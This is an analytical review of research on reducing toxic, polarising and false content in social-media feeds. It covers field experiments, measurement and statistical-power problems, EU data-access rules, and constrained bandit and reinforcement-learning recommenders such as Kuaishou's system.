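*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured the commercial cost of removing hostile material. The researchers recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The cut-off was a toxicity score of 0.3, meant to capture anything that three in ten human raters would call toxic. This hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

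Participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Some of the lost time went to competitors, since participants spent 22% longer on a set of related websites, mainly other social media, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that acts alone may therefore lose users to rivals, and a rule that covers all platforms should reduce the losses for each.

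Among people who saw less toxicity, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension never hid what they wrote themselves.

Lower engagement did not necessarily mean users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which suggests they were curious about material they would rather not have seen. Profanity without hatred had no such effect, and people found those posts more entertaining.

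Removing toxic content can also harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report a later trial with 664 desktop users, which ran for six weeks in two waves, one of them during the 2024 election campaign. Hiding toxic content worsened an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD, and the share of people above a common cut-off for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that participants felt lonelier and, with fewer badly behaved people to compare themselves with, thought less well of their own morals. The Challenge found no change in well-being, but its rankers mostly moved or replaced posts, and its questionnaire measured general well-being, not symptoms. The 2026 finding is surprising enough to need replication, but a platform that limits toxic posts should still check its users'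 mental health as well as count the posts.

### Whether a platform-wide change would do more

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everybody. Their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised should also share material that is less polarising, which would reach their friends. Writers might also adapt to the new ranking.

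The argument about phones is the strongest. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but participants averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in their desktop browsers, so the rankers left most of what they saw unchanged. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X in the browser, and the effect appears to have been larger. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1, but their figure is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties, while Piccardi's is a change in warmth towards the other party only. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmer feelings towards the other party, the comparable figure is roughly 0.7. More exposure may explain the difference, though the trials also used different rankers and lasted for different lengths of time.

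The toxicity experiment supports the argument about sharing, since people exposed to less toxicity wrote less of it. Nobody has tested how writers would respond to these rankers. Writers might become more civil, or they might learn to phrase attacks so that the classifiers score them as compassionate.

Drop-out limits what we can conclude from the Challenge. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the main sample, which included keeping it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People left at similar rates whichever feed they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may differ from ordinary users. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic also made up 62% of the sample. This imbalance is less of a concern because the estimated effect on polarisation was nearly the same for Democrats (−0.026 SD)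 as for everybody else (−0.032 SD).

The altered feeds began between early September and late October, depending on the ranker and platform, and the last survey took place in January, so the researchers did not measure attitudes after six months of treatment. The estimates also include answers from the week before the election, when some participants' Facebook feeds had been altered for only about two weeks. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the result is close to the lasting effect. That may be true of how people use a platform, but it is less certain for feelings about political parties.

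### The price in engagement

The clearest estimate of lost engagement is for Facebook, where Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced desktop time by about 7%, close to the 9% reduction when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. Results on X are mixed. Four of the five rankers in the Challenge increased time on X, two of them significantly, and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic increased it by about 16%. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate.

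Across all three platforms, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced time spent by 0.06 minutes a day, which is under 1% and indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 4% to a gain of about 3%. Polarisation also fell, so Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to trade engagement for social benefit. However, extra time on X does not offset any loss for Facebook or Reddit. The Challenge also measured time rather than revenue, and in the toxicity experiment Facebook's advertising views fell three times as much as time spent did.

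A ranking can also reduce engagement without reducing polarisation. Diverse Approval cut time spent on X by 17% but had no significant effect on feelings about the parties. The loss of engagement evidently depends on what replaces the removed posts, as well as on how many the ranker removes.

None of these rankers was designed to reduce hostility with the least loss of engagement. The two Perspective rankers sorted posts by their wording alone, regardless of how likely each user was to respond. If the training succeeded, a recommender trained to maximise engagement under a limit on hostile posts should lose no more engagement than a cruder ranker that shows the same number of hostile posts. But it would also favour the most provocative posts that narrowly avoid being classed as hostile, and nobody has tested whether a feed full of those would still make people warmer towards the other party.

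## Measuring polarisation and misinformation well enough to limit them

A recommender can stay within a limit only if its data include a measure of what is being limited. A cap on articles from low-rated sources requires only a list of source ratings, and the software can check each feed before sending it. A limit on how much colder users may become towards the other political party is much harder to apply, because somebody has to ask users how they feel, and most users will never answer.

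### The available signals

| Signal | Delay | Main errors | Relation to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier, such as a toxicity score | Seconds or less | Wrong labels, repeated on every similar post | Describes the post, not its effect on the reader |
| Question placed in the feed | Days | Few answers per person, passing moods | Records a reaction soon after exposure |
| Attitude survey | Months | Large differences between people, drop-out | Asks about the attitude itself |

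The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected all of these in very different quantities. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, and a classifier can score every one. Each week, they put one of five questions, chosen at random, into each participant's feed, so a participant got any particular question about once every five weeks. The full surveys drew 5,700 responses in the week before the election and 3,739 about ten weeks later.

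The delay makes learning difficult as well as slow. Participants saw an average of about 21,000 items each over the six months. If someone's answer is colder in January than it was in August, there is no way to tell from the answer which of those items caused the change, whereas a classifier scores each post separately.

Stray and colleagues note that asking people what happened to them on a platform in the past two weeks detects changes in ranking more readily than asking about broad attitudes. But the effects detected this way may not last as long. In the ten-day trial on X, differences in anger and sadness appeared in answers to the feed questions but not in the final survey.

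Classifier scores measure the harm even less directly. When Meta removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation in 2020, exposure fell by about 70% but beliefs did not measurably change. A recommender could therefore satisfy a constraint on exposure without measurably changing beliefs.

Even exposure can be miscounted. The Challenge had planned to report engagement per post seen, but a software fault made its record of Facebook views unreliable before September. An exposure constraint needs the same count of views, because it limits the share of what a user sees that is of a given kind. Platforms keep better records of their own feeds, but outsiders checking those records could have the same problem.

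### Detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations

The pooled effect of the Challenge's rankers on affective polarisation, 0.027 SD, gives an idea of how small a change a survey would have to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the effect really is that large, the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

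n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance test and 0.84 to the 80% power. With d = 0.027, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.000729, or about 21,500 people in each group.

Adjusting for the answers people gave before the trial reduces the number of participants required, because much of the variation between people was already there at the start. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it from 21,500 to about 7,700.

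The Challenge made an adjustment of this kind, but the trial was still slightly too small. Its standard error was about 0.012 SD, so it had 80% power only for effects of about 0.033 SD or more. Underpowered trials tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because a small effect reaches statistical significance mainly when chance has pushed the estimate up. The true effect may well be below 0.027 SD.

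Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. To detect a 0.01 SD increase in polarisation from a new policy, a platform would need about 157,000 people in each group. If only 1.3% of those invited took part, as on Facebook in 2020, it would have to invite about 24 million people. The largest platforms could do this occasionally, but not every time a learning algorithm updates its policy. They also could not apply the limit to individual users, because the effect is about one thirty-seventh of the ordinary spread between people.

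### False alarms when false posts are rare

Classifiers avoid the problem of sample size, but when false posts are rare, most of the posts they flag can be sound. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of false posts and 95% of sound ones, and 1% of 10,000 posts are false. It flags 95 of the 100 false posts and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged posts are false.

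The rarer false posts are, the smaller the share of alarms that are right. In September 2021, 0.47% of tweeted links led to unreliable sites. If the same share of posts were false, about 8% of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right when 1% of posts are false, the classifier would have to flag fewer than 1% of accurate posts.

False positives matter for a limit on flagged posts as well as for removing single posts. If 5% of accurate posts are wrongly flagged, a feed without any false posts would still breach a 2% cap, and the recommender could comply only by dropping accurate posts.

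A platform that knows the error rates can correct the total:

estimated share of false posts = (flagged share − 0.05) ÷ 0.90

In the example, the flagged share is 5.9% and the formula correctly gives 1%. But suppose the classifier actually flags 5.5% of sound posts, perhaps because the news has changed since it was trained. The formula then gives 1.55%, which is 55% too high.

Classifiers also wrongly flag some content that a platform would want to keep. Stray and colleagues dropped Perspective's classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language from one of their rankers because these classifiers flagged constructive posts too often.

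Checking a classifier takes human labels, which are scarce even for simple questions. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, used data from a website where people vote on whether a film contains any of 137 things that might upset viewers, such as a kidnapping or the death of a parent. Of about 4.5 million combinations of film and warning, 3.5 million had no votes. In 96% of the combinations with votes, at least three-quarters of voters agreed. Agreement would probably be lower for political claims, since, as Kovacs and colleagues point out, people often dispute the definition of misinformation. A film also stays in circulation for decades, while a news post has usually reached most of its readers before anybody can vote on it.

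### What source ratings miss

Rating outlets avoids having to judge each post, but it misclassifies false posts that link to well-rated outlets and true posts that link to low-rated ones. Suppose 1% of posts link to low-rated outlets and half of those posts are false, while the other 99% link to well-rated outlets and 1% of those are false. Out of 10,000 posts, 50 false ones would link to low-rated outlets and 99 to well-rated outlets. Removing every post that links to a low-rated outlet would leave about two-thirds of the false posts in place and remove 50 true ones.

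These proportions are invented, but the gap can be large in practice, as the estimate for unflagged posts about Covid vaccines shows. A respectable newspaper can also mislead without printing anything false, for instance by reporting that someone died shortly after a vaccination when the cause of death is still unknown. A source rating counts that story as reliable, and a classifier trained to spot false statements might too.

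### Effects that pass between users

Surveys usually compare users who get a new ranking with users who don't. This comparison misses the effects users have on one another. Suppose a ranking makes people half as likely to share hostile posts, and a platform tries it on 1% of its users. Nearly all of a participant's friends are outside the trial and keep sharing as before. If everyone had the new ranking, half of those shares would never reach the participant's feed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures only the direct effect of seeing different content. Any benefit that spreads to the control group also shrinks the measured difference.

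Assigning whole groups of friends, or whole towns, to the same feed captures more of the effect. But friends resemble each other, so surveying a hundred friends gives less information than surveying a hundred strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3, so a study that would otherwise need 21,500 people needs about 64,000.

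Even this would miss how writers respond to ranking, which Clementson wants researchers to study alongside its effects on readers. A politician with a national audience won't write differently because one town has a new feed. To measure that response, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country, and could then compare that country only with other countries or with the period before the change, when much else was different.

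### Waiting for users to adapt

People also need time to adjust to a ranking, as they follow new accounts, drop old ones and visit more or less often. If half of the remaining adjustment happens every three weeks, which roughly fits the three months that Stray and colleagues allow for it, 21% of the final effect has appeared after one week and 94% after 12 weeks. An effect that will eventually reach 0.027 SD is therefore still below 0.006 SD after one week, and detecting it at that point would take about half a million people in each group.

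Waiting the 12 weeks is cheaper, but it allows only about four measurements a year, and the ranking has to stay the same throughout each one. X changed at least two of its ranking weights between August and December 2026. If a learner updated its policy every week, each measurement would mix the effects of a dozen policies.

### The lack of a neutral feed

A limit can be relative, for example that a feed may contain no more hostile posts than the user would otherwise see, but it is hard to decide which alternative feed to use as the baseline. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranked feed had more uncivil content than a chronological one but much less content from untrustworthy sources. If the chronological feed were the baseline, the ranked feed would breach a limit on incivility and easily meet one on misinformation.

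The user's own history is another baseline. Kovacs and colleagues divide the share of recommendations that carry a given warning by the share of items in the user's history that do. If 10% of the films somebody has watched are violent and 15% of the recommended ones are, the recommender amplifies violence by 50%. This works reasonably well for a fixed set of film ratings, but on a live feed much of the history consists of earlier recommendations. Suppose a rule lets a feed show at most 10% more hostile posts than the user saw the month before. A feed that starts at 10% hostile can go to 11%, then 12.1%, and reach about 31% within a year without breaking the rule.

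One baseline that the recommender can't move in this way would be the user's "natural shift", which is how their preferences would have changed without the recommender. Nobody can observe that directly. An absolute limit needs no baseline, but somebody still has to justify the number.

### Proxies under pressure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. It may track the harm well in ordinary data but stop tracking it once a recommender is trained to optimise the proxy, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, Stray and colleagues tried a nuance classifier but left it out because, with poor training data, it responded mostly to the length of a comment. A recommender trained to maximise its score would have learned to promote long comments, including insulting ones.

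The classifier from the earlier calculation can fail in the same way, although it is right about 95% of posts. If the platform removes everything it flags, 5 false posts and 9,405 sound ones remain, so only 0.05% of the pool is false. A feed drawn at random from this pool would contain almost no false posts. But a recommender picks the posts that users are most likely to respond to. If the five missed posts are the most engaging, they will all be among the top 50, and 10% of the feed will be false. That is ten times the share in the original pool, and the classifier would flag none of them. This is the extreme case, but any tendency for the missed posts to be more engaging would raise the share of false posts in the feed.

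Survey measures are proxies too. The thermometer gap also narrows when people cool towards their own party, which accounted for about half of the change in the Challenge. Someone who keeps rating the other party at 25 but lowers their own from 80 to 60 counts as 20 degrees less polarised, though they feel no better about the other side. A recommendation policy could therefore satisfy a limit on the gap by making people cynical about politics in general. Limiting the fall in warmth towards the other party would be closer to what most people mean by limiting polarisation.

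One safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the posts that users saw. If 1% of a sample of 1,000 posts are false, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise to 10% even if the classifier misses it. The check works for the platform as a whole, not for each user, and it still depends on people agreeing about what is false. Surveys every few months could similarly test whether a limit on hostile posts still improves users' attitudes.

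### Outside access to platform data in late 2026

Platforms could do all of this with their own data, but outsiders have fewer tools for checking the results than they had a few years ago. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Both tools were of limited use for this purpose, because records of posts do not show what each user saw.

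Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to fill the gap by giving researchers two routes to platform data, which the Irish media regulator describes in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to a platform for data that are already public. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets the researchers and then requests non-public data from the platform for them. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that the vetted route can cover personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, which are needed to check an exposure constraint. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on different users and could supply the large samples that independent trials lack.

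The vetted route opened in late October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues in which platforms are supposed to list it are superficial.

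DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data. A team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria, including independence from commercial interests and data security. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so unfamiliarity with the rules does little to explain the rejection.

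The Commission has begun to enforce researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching its obligations under the Act, including those to researchers. In July 2026 it accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers public data free of charge and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to do this. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for an audit.

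Meta and TikTok have faced preliminary findings on researchers' access since October 2025, and the European Commission had listed no final decision against either as of 24 July 2026. Meta gave binding commitments in November, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes changes to reporting and complaints, not to research access. Reddit, one of the platforms in the Challenge, has until the end of December to meet the Act's extra duties for very large platforms, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

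Regulators can get some figures that researchers can't. In February 2026 Britain's Ofcom demanded data from Meta, TikTok and X that included how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged the demand in the High Court and lost in October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). The number of users exposed is close to what an exposure constraint would limit, but it goes to the regulator and does not measure the effects of that exposure. Independent researchers still rely largely on volunteers who install a browser extension or share their own records, and their studies rarely have close to 21,500 people in each group.

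## Constrained learning: proofs, offline tests and a live deployment

An ordinary bandit ends up showing each type of user whatever gets the most clicks, so a reader who slightly prefers one party's news may end up seeing nothing else. The simplest remedy is to limit how much of each kind of content a feed contains.

### Exposure limits in bandits

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, sort content into groups and give each group i a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ:

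ℓᵢ ≤ probability that the next item comes from group i ≤ uᵢ

The limits apply at every request and to every type of user. In the paper's example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may make up more than 75% of anyone's feed. At least a quarter of what a Republican sees therefore leans Democratic, though the recommender can still pick the Democratic-leaning articles that this reader is most likely to click on. If there were also a third group of neutral articles, the recommender could fill that quarter with neutral news instead, so a platform that wanted readers to see the other side would also have to set a minimum share for each side's articles.

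The faster of the two algorithms keeps a running average of the reward from each article. It usually draws the next article from the mix with the highest estimated reward that satisfies the limits. Occasionally, and less often over time, it draws from a fixed mix that also satisfies them, so that it keeps learning about other articles. The limits therefore hold from the first request, even during exploration. But they only limit probabilities, so under a 75% cap, ten recommendations in a row will still all come from the reader's own side about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

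Celis and colleagues proved that the total reward lost through learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero. They measured this loss against the best policy that obeys the limits, so the theorem does not bound the reward lost to the limits themselves. They point out that the loss compared with an unconstrained policy can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if the most popular article belongs to a group with a cap near zero, the platform gives up most of that article's reward at every request.

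With two groups of articles, if the user's favourite brings α more reward than the best article from the other group, a lower limit of ℓ on the other group's share reduces the reward by ℓα per request. In one simulation the two articles had rewards of 0.82 and 0.72, so a 25% lower limit reduced the reward by 0.025, or about 3%, and the algorithms' measured losses were close to this. A second test used the reading records of 21 people and assumed that articles from a category they never read would bring no reward. Under the tightest limits, the algorithms did hardly better than picking at random within the limits. The reward lost to a diversity rule grows with the strength of a reader's preferences and is largest for committed partisans, whose feeds the rule would change most.

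*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype that shows an ordinary bandit's news feed beside a constrained one, with limits that users can set. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the theoretical work, reports that the method could control polarisation in tests on articles labelled conservative or liberal. The algorithm controls how one-sided a feed is, but the 2020 Facebook experiment with like-minded sources suggests that this does not guarantee that its readers will be less polarised.

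#### Limits that depend on what others see

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, object that setting these limits would require a regulator to decide how much fashion or world news everyone should get, a decision they expect to be divisive. They instead tie each user's feed to what other users see.

Their first attempt kept every user's mix within a set distance of the average mix, and they proved that this constraint puts the whole burden on the minority. Suppose 60 users click only on left-wing items and 40 only on right-wing ones, and each user's share of left-wing items must stay within 30 percentage points of the average. The arrangement that earns the most clicks shows the majority only left-wing items and the minority an equal mix of both.

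Their revised rule is

user's share of a category ≥ γ × average share of that category across all users

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the rule is, and has nothing to do with the discount factor. If right-wing news makes up 20% of what users see on average and γ is 0.5, every feed must contain at least 10% right-wing news. For the 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing users, a γ of 0.5 means that the majority sees 20% right-wing items and the minority 30% left-wing ones. The minority still gives up more, but the difference is much smaller. Each round of 100 recommendations now earns 76 clicks, compared with 100 under full personalisation and 80 under the first rule. Real losses should be lower, since few people refuse to click on anything from the other side.

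Borgs and colleagues also proved bounds on how far an algorithm falls short of the best policy under the rule while it learns. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall per request after T requests per user is at most proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many requests halve the bound. For γ up to 0.5, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a test on film ratings from 58 people, the rule reduced users' satisfaction only slightly. But people who prefer thrillers often like romances too, and Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that film bubbles are probably less harmful than political ones.

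The rule would backfire if applied to misinformation. If unreliable sources supply 0.5% of what users see on average, mostly to a small group who seek them out, a γ of 0.5 would require the platform to make them at least 0.25% of what every user sees. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't distinguish the interests of a protected minority from the output of hate groups or trolls. A platform would have to exclude such material first, or set an upper limit on it of the kind Celis and colleagues use.

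Borgs and colleagues also analyse a version in which an outside auditor enforces the rule. The auditor sees only what each user was shown, not the underlying probabilities, and charges the platform at the end of the period for every shortfall. If the charge is low, the platform earns more by paying it and continuing to personalise. In the film data, the platform stopped personalising and obeyed even the strictest version of the rule once the charge was high enough.

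### Limits on long-run totals

Bandits treat preferences as fixed, so they can't represent a recommendation that does harm later by changing the user. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can. It adds a cost to each step of an ordinary MDP and limits the expected total:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

γ is again the discount factor, r is the reward, c is the cost (say, 1 for each hostile post) and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

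The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The policy trains on r − λc instead of r. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's total cost C and adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (C − d))

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the limit is three hostile posts per session and the step size is 0.01. With invented numbers of posts, and ignoring discounting, training might go like this:

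| Round | Price λ, in clicks | Hostile posts per session | Over or under the limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | +6 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 5 | +2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 | −1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3 | 0 | 0.07 |

With the final penalty, the policy shows a hostile post only if it is expected to bring at least 0.07 more clicks, including later ones, than the best alternative. The penalty also approximates how many clicks the platform would gain by allowing one more hostile post per session.

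Unlike the constrained bandits, this method breaks the limit while it learns. If a platform trains it on the live feed, real users see the nine hostile posts of round 1. The platform can train it on recorded data instead, but must then estimate how users would have responded to feeds they never saw.

### Average limits and individual users

A CMDP limits an expected total, which is an average over all the users the policy serves, so a policy can stay within the limit while changing one user a great deal. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing a partisan user opposing items makes that user click more on their own side's items. Suppose five strong-left users each click on left-wing items with probability 0.4, the mean rise in that probability is limited to 0.07, and only one of the five reacts to right-wing items in this way. The policy can raise that user's probability from 0.4 to the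 cap of 0.75 and leave the others unchanged. The mean rise is then 0.35 ÷ 5 = 0.07, which is within the limit, and the policy gains about six clicks over 30 recommendations.

If all five were equally easy to harden, the policy would gain slightly more, about seven clicks, by hardening several of them, each to a lesser degree. The average limit is therefore most misleading when a few users are much more susceptible than the rest. A limit of 0.07 for each user would let the policy show the susceptible user only one right-wing item, for a gain of less than one click. But surveys are too imprecise to enforce such a limit, so individual limits are practical only for exposure.

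A limit can also apply to the worst-affected group, such as a cap on the average rise among the most affected fifth of users. In the example, that figure is 0.35, five times the mean. *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh and colleagues, 2020) proposed an approach for the worst-off users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using RL to balance engagement against a measure of harm called "health risk". A limit for the worst-affected group fits the evidence on misinformation better than an average limit, because a small minority accounts for most of the exposure. It still needs a measure of harm that is reliable for the most affected users, who are few and often untypical.

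A policy that is beneficial overall can still leave many people worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses mainly medical examples. In one, which has two stages of treatment, four patients get the best total outcome, 30, when all have surgery at both stages, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter. The paper's method subtracts from the reward a penalty for the estimated rate of harm.

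Nobody experiences both treatments at once, so the data can't show how closely a person's two possible outcomes are correlated. A platform that promised to make no user more hostile therefore could not show that it had kept its promise. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions about the correlation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD on average. If the correlation were 0.8, Li and colleagues' formula would imply that 48% of people ended up more polarised than they would have been with the ordinary feed. If it were 0.99, the figure would be 42%.

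### Kuaishou's live system

Kuaishou's short-video feed is a rare documented case of constrained RL on a working platform. Cai and colleagues model the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with set minimums for responses such as likes and shares. These minimums protect forms of engagement that the platform values, and none of them concerns hostility, falsehood or users' opinions. A minimum for comments could favour provocative videos, much as Facebook's extra weight on comments reportedly encouraged political attacks.

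The engineers found that the standard Lagrangian method worked poorly with rare responses. Every view produces some watch time, but in the public dataset they used for offline tests, users liked 1.61% of the videos they were shown, commented on 0.24% and pressed "hate" on 0.048%. A single model that predicts a weighted sum of these responses mostly learns to predict watch time. Each limit also needs its own multiplier, and testing combinations is slow because each trial requires retraining the policy.

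Their alternative is a two-stage actor-critic. An actor is a policy, and a critic is a model that estimates the future reward the actor will collect. In the first stage, the engineers train a separate actor and critic for each secondary response, for instance an actor that maximises likes and nothing else. In the second, they train the main actor to maximise watch time while staying close to the actors from the first stage. With one secondary actor, the ideal probability of showing a video is proportional to

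q × exp(A ÷ λ)

where q is the probability that the secondary actor would show it, A is how much more watch time the video should bring than the policy's average, and λ sets how closely the main actor must follow the secondary one. Suppose the secondary actor would show video 1 with probability 0.6 and video 2 with probability 0.4, and that A is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 1, the main actor shows video 2 64% of the time. With λ = 5 it stays closer to the secondary actor and shows video 2 only 45% of the time.

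Staying close to a policy that earns many likes will usually protect likes, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number. Cai and colleagues proved that the formula solves the second-stage problem, but they didn't prove that the original minimums hold. They also used the same λ for every secondary response and chose its value by experiment, so it doesn't increase when likes fall too low. The method replaces the hard limits of the CMDP with a general tendency to stay close to policies that do well on the other measures.

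The offline tests used records from 26,858 users to estimate how each method would have performed, giving more weight to recorded views that the new policy would have been likely to choose. Compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommender, the standard method increased watch time by 1.70% but also increased the rate of "hate" responses by 28.1%. The same method with a separate critic for each response reduced "hate" by 8.5%. The two-stage method reduced it by 18.8% and increased watch time by 2.23%. A method that tried to balance all the responses, without putting watch time first, reduced "hate" by 57% but also reduced watch time by 7.4%.

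The 28% rise suggests that a rare harm can be hard to limit, although the standard method, as Cai and colleagues describe it, uses multipliers set in advance. A multiplier that kept rising while "hate" was over a limit might have done better, if the critic could detect such a faint signal. Links to unreliable sites make up about 0.5% of tweeted links, so they are rarer than likes on Kuaishou and only about twice as common as comments there.

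In the live test, the engineers split users at random between the platform's default ranker and three RL policies. They trained the policies for a couple of days, then stopped updating them and compared results within a single day. The table shows the change relative to the default ranker.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian method | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
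| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The platform's rule of thumb is that a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant. By this measure, the two-stage method increased watch time, shares and downloads. Comments, one of the responses the method was meant to protect, fell by an amount that could be chance, though Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to a natural conflict with watch time. The test shows that a platform can run constrained RL at scale without losing its main source of revenue, but it was much too short to reveal any effect on users' opinions.

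An engineer could use the same method for a social goal by training a first-stage actor to avoid hostile videos and keeping the main actor close to it. Nobody has reported doing this on a live platform.

### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

A platform might instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and let the learning algorithm find the best compromise. Chee and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, proved that the penalty has no effect in one important case.

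In their model, the recommender never shows harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere. At each step, the user either clicks on a recommendation, with probability p, or ignores the recommendations and chooses freely from everything available. A fraction h of those free choices is harmful. The recommender maximises clicks minus a penalty λ for harm:

p − λ(1 − p)h

This can be rewritten as (1 + λh)p − λh. If the user's preferences are fixed, so is h, and the expression always increases with p. The best policy is then to maximise clicks, whatever the size of the penalty.

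The result changes once recommendations can alter preferences, because h then depends on what the user has been watching. Suppose a violent but permitted film has an 80% chance of a click, and regularly watching such films leaves the user with h = 0.3. A comedy has a 75% chance, and regularly watching comedies leaves h at 0.1. With λ = 10, the violent film's long-run score is 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the comedy's is 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5. The comedy is therefore the better choice in the long run, but a recommender that treats h as fixed always picks the violent film.

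Chee and colleagues also proved that a common shortcut can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. The shortcut is to find the best policy for the user's present tastes, work out where that policy would leave those tastes, find the best policy for the new tastes, and so on. Each search treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty never affects the outcome. Their algorithm instead calculates how a small change in the policy would affect clicks and harm, both directly and through the tastes that the user will eventually settle into. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the total.

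They tested this on film data in five genres, with 100 films and 100 users in each. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. For science fiction, compared with the best policy for the users' initial tastes, the remedy raised the long-run probability of a click from 0.749 to 0.812 and lowered that of harm from 0.054 to 0.037. For fantasy, it did no better than the shortcut on harm and got slightly fewer clicks.

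The test took users' tastes from real ratings but simulated their reactions with the same rule the algorithm assumed, that people drift towards whatever they watch. It therefore shows how well the algorithm works when that rule is right. If opposing content instead pushes people away, as in a model like Kasirzadeh and Evans's, the same calculation could recommend the wrong items.

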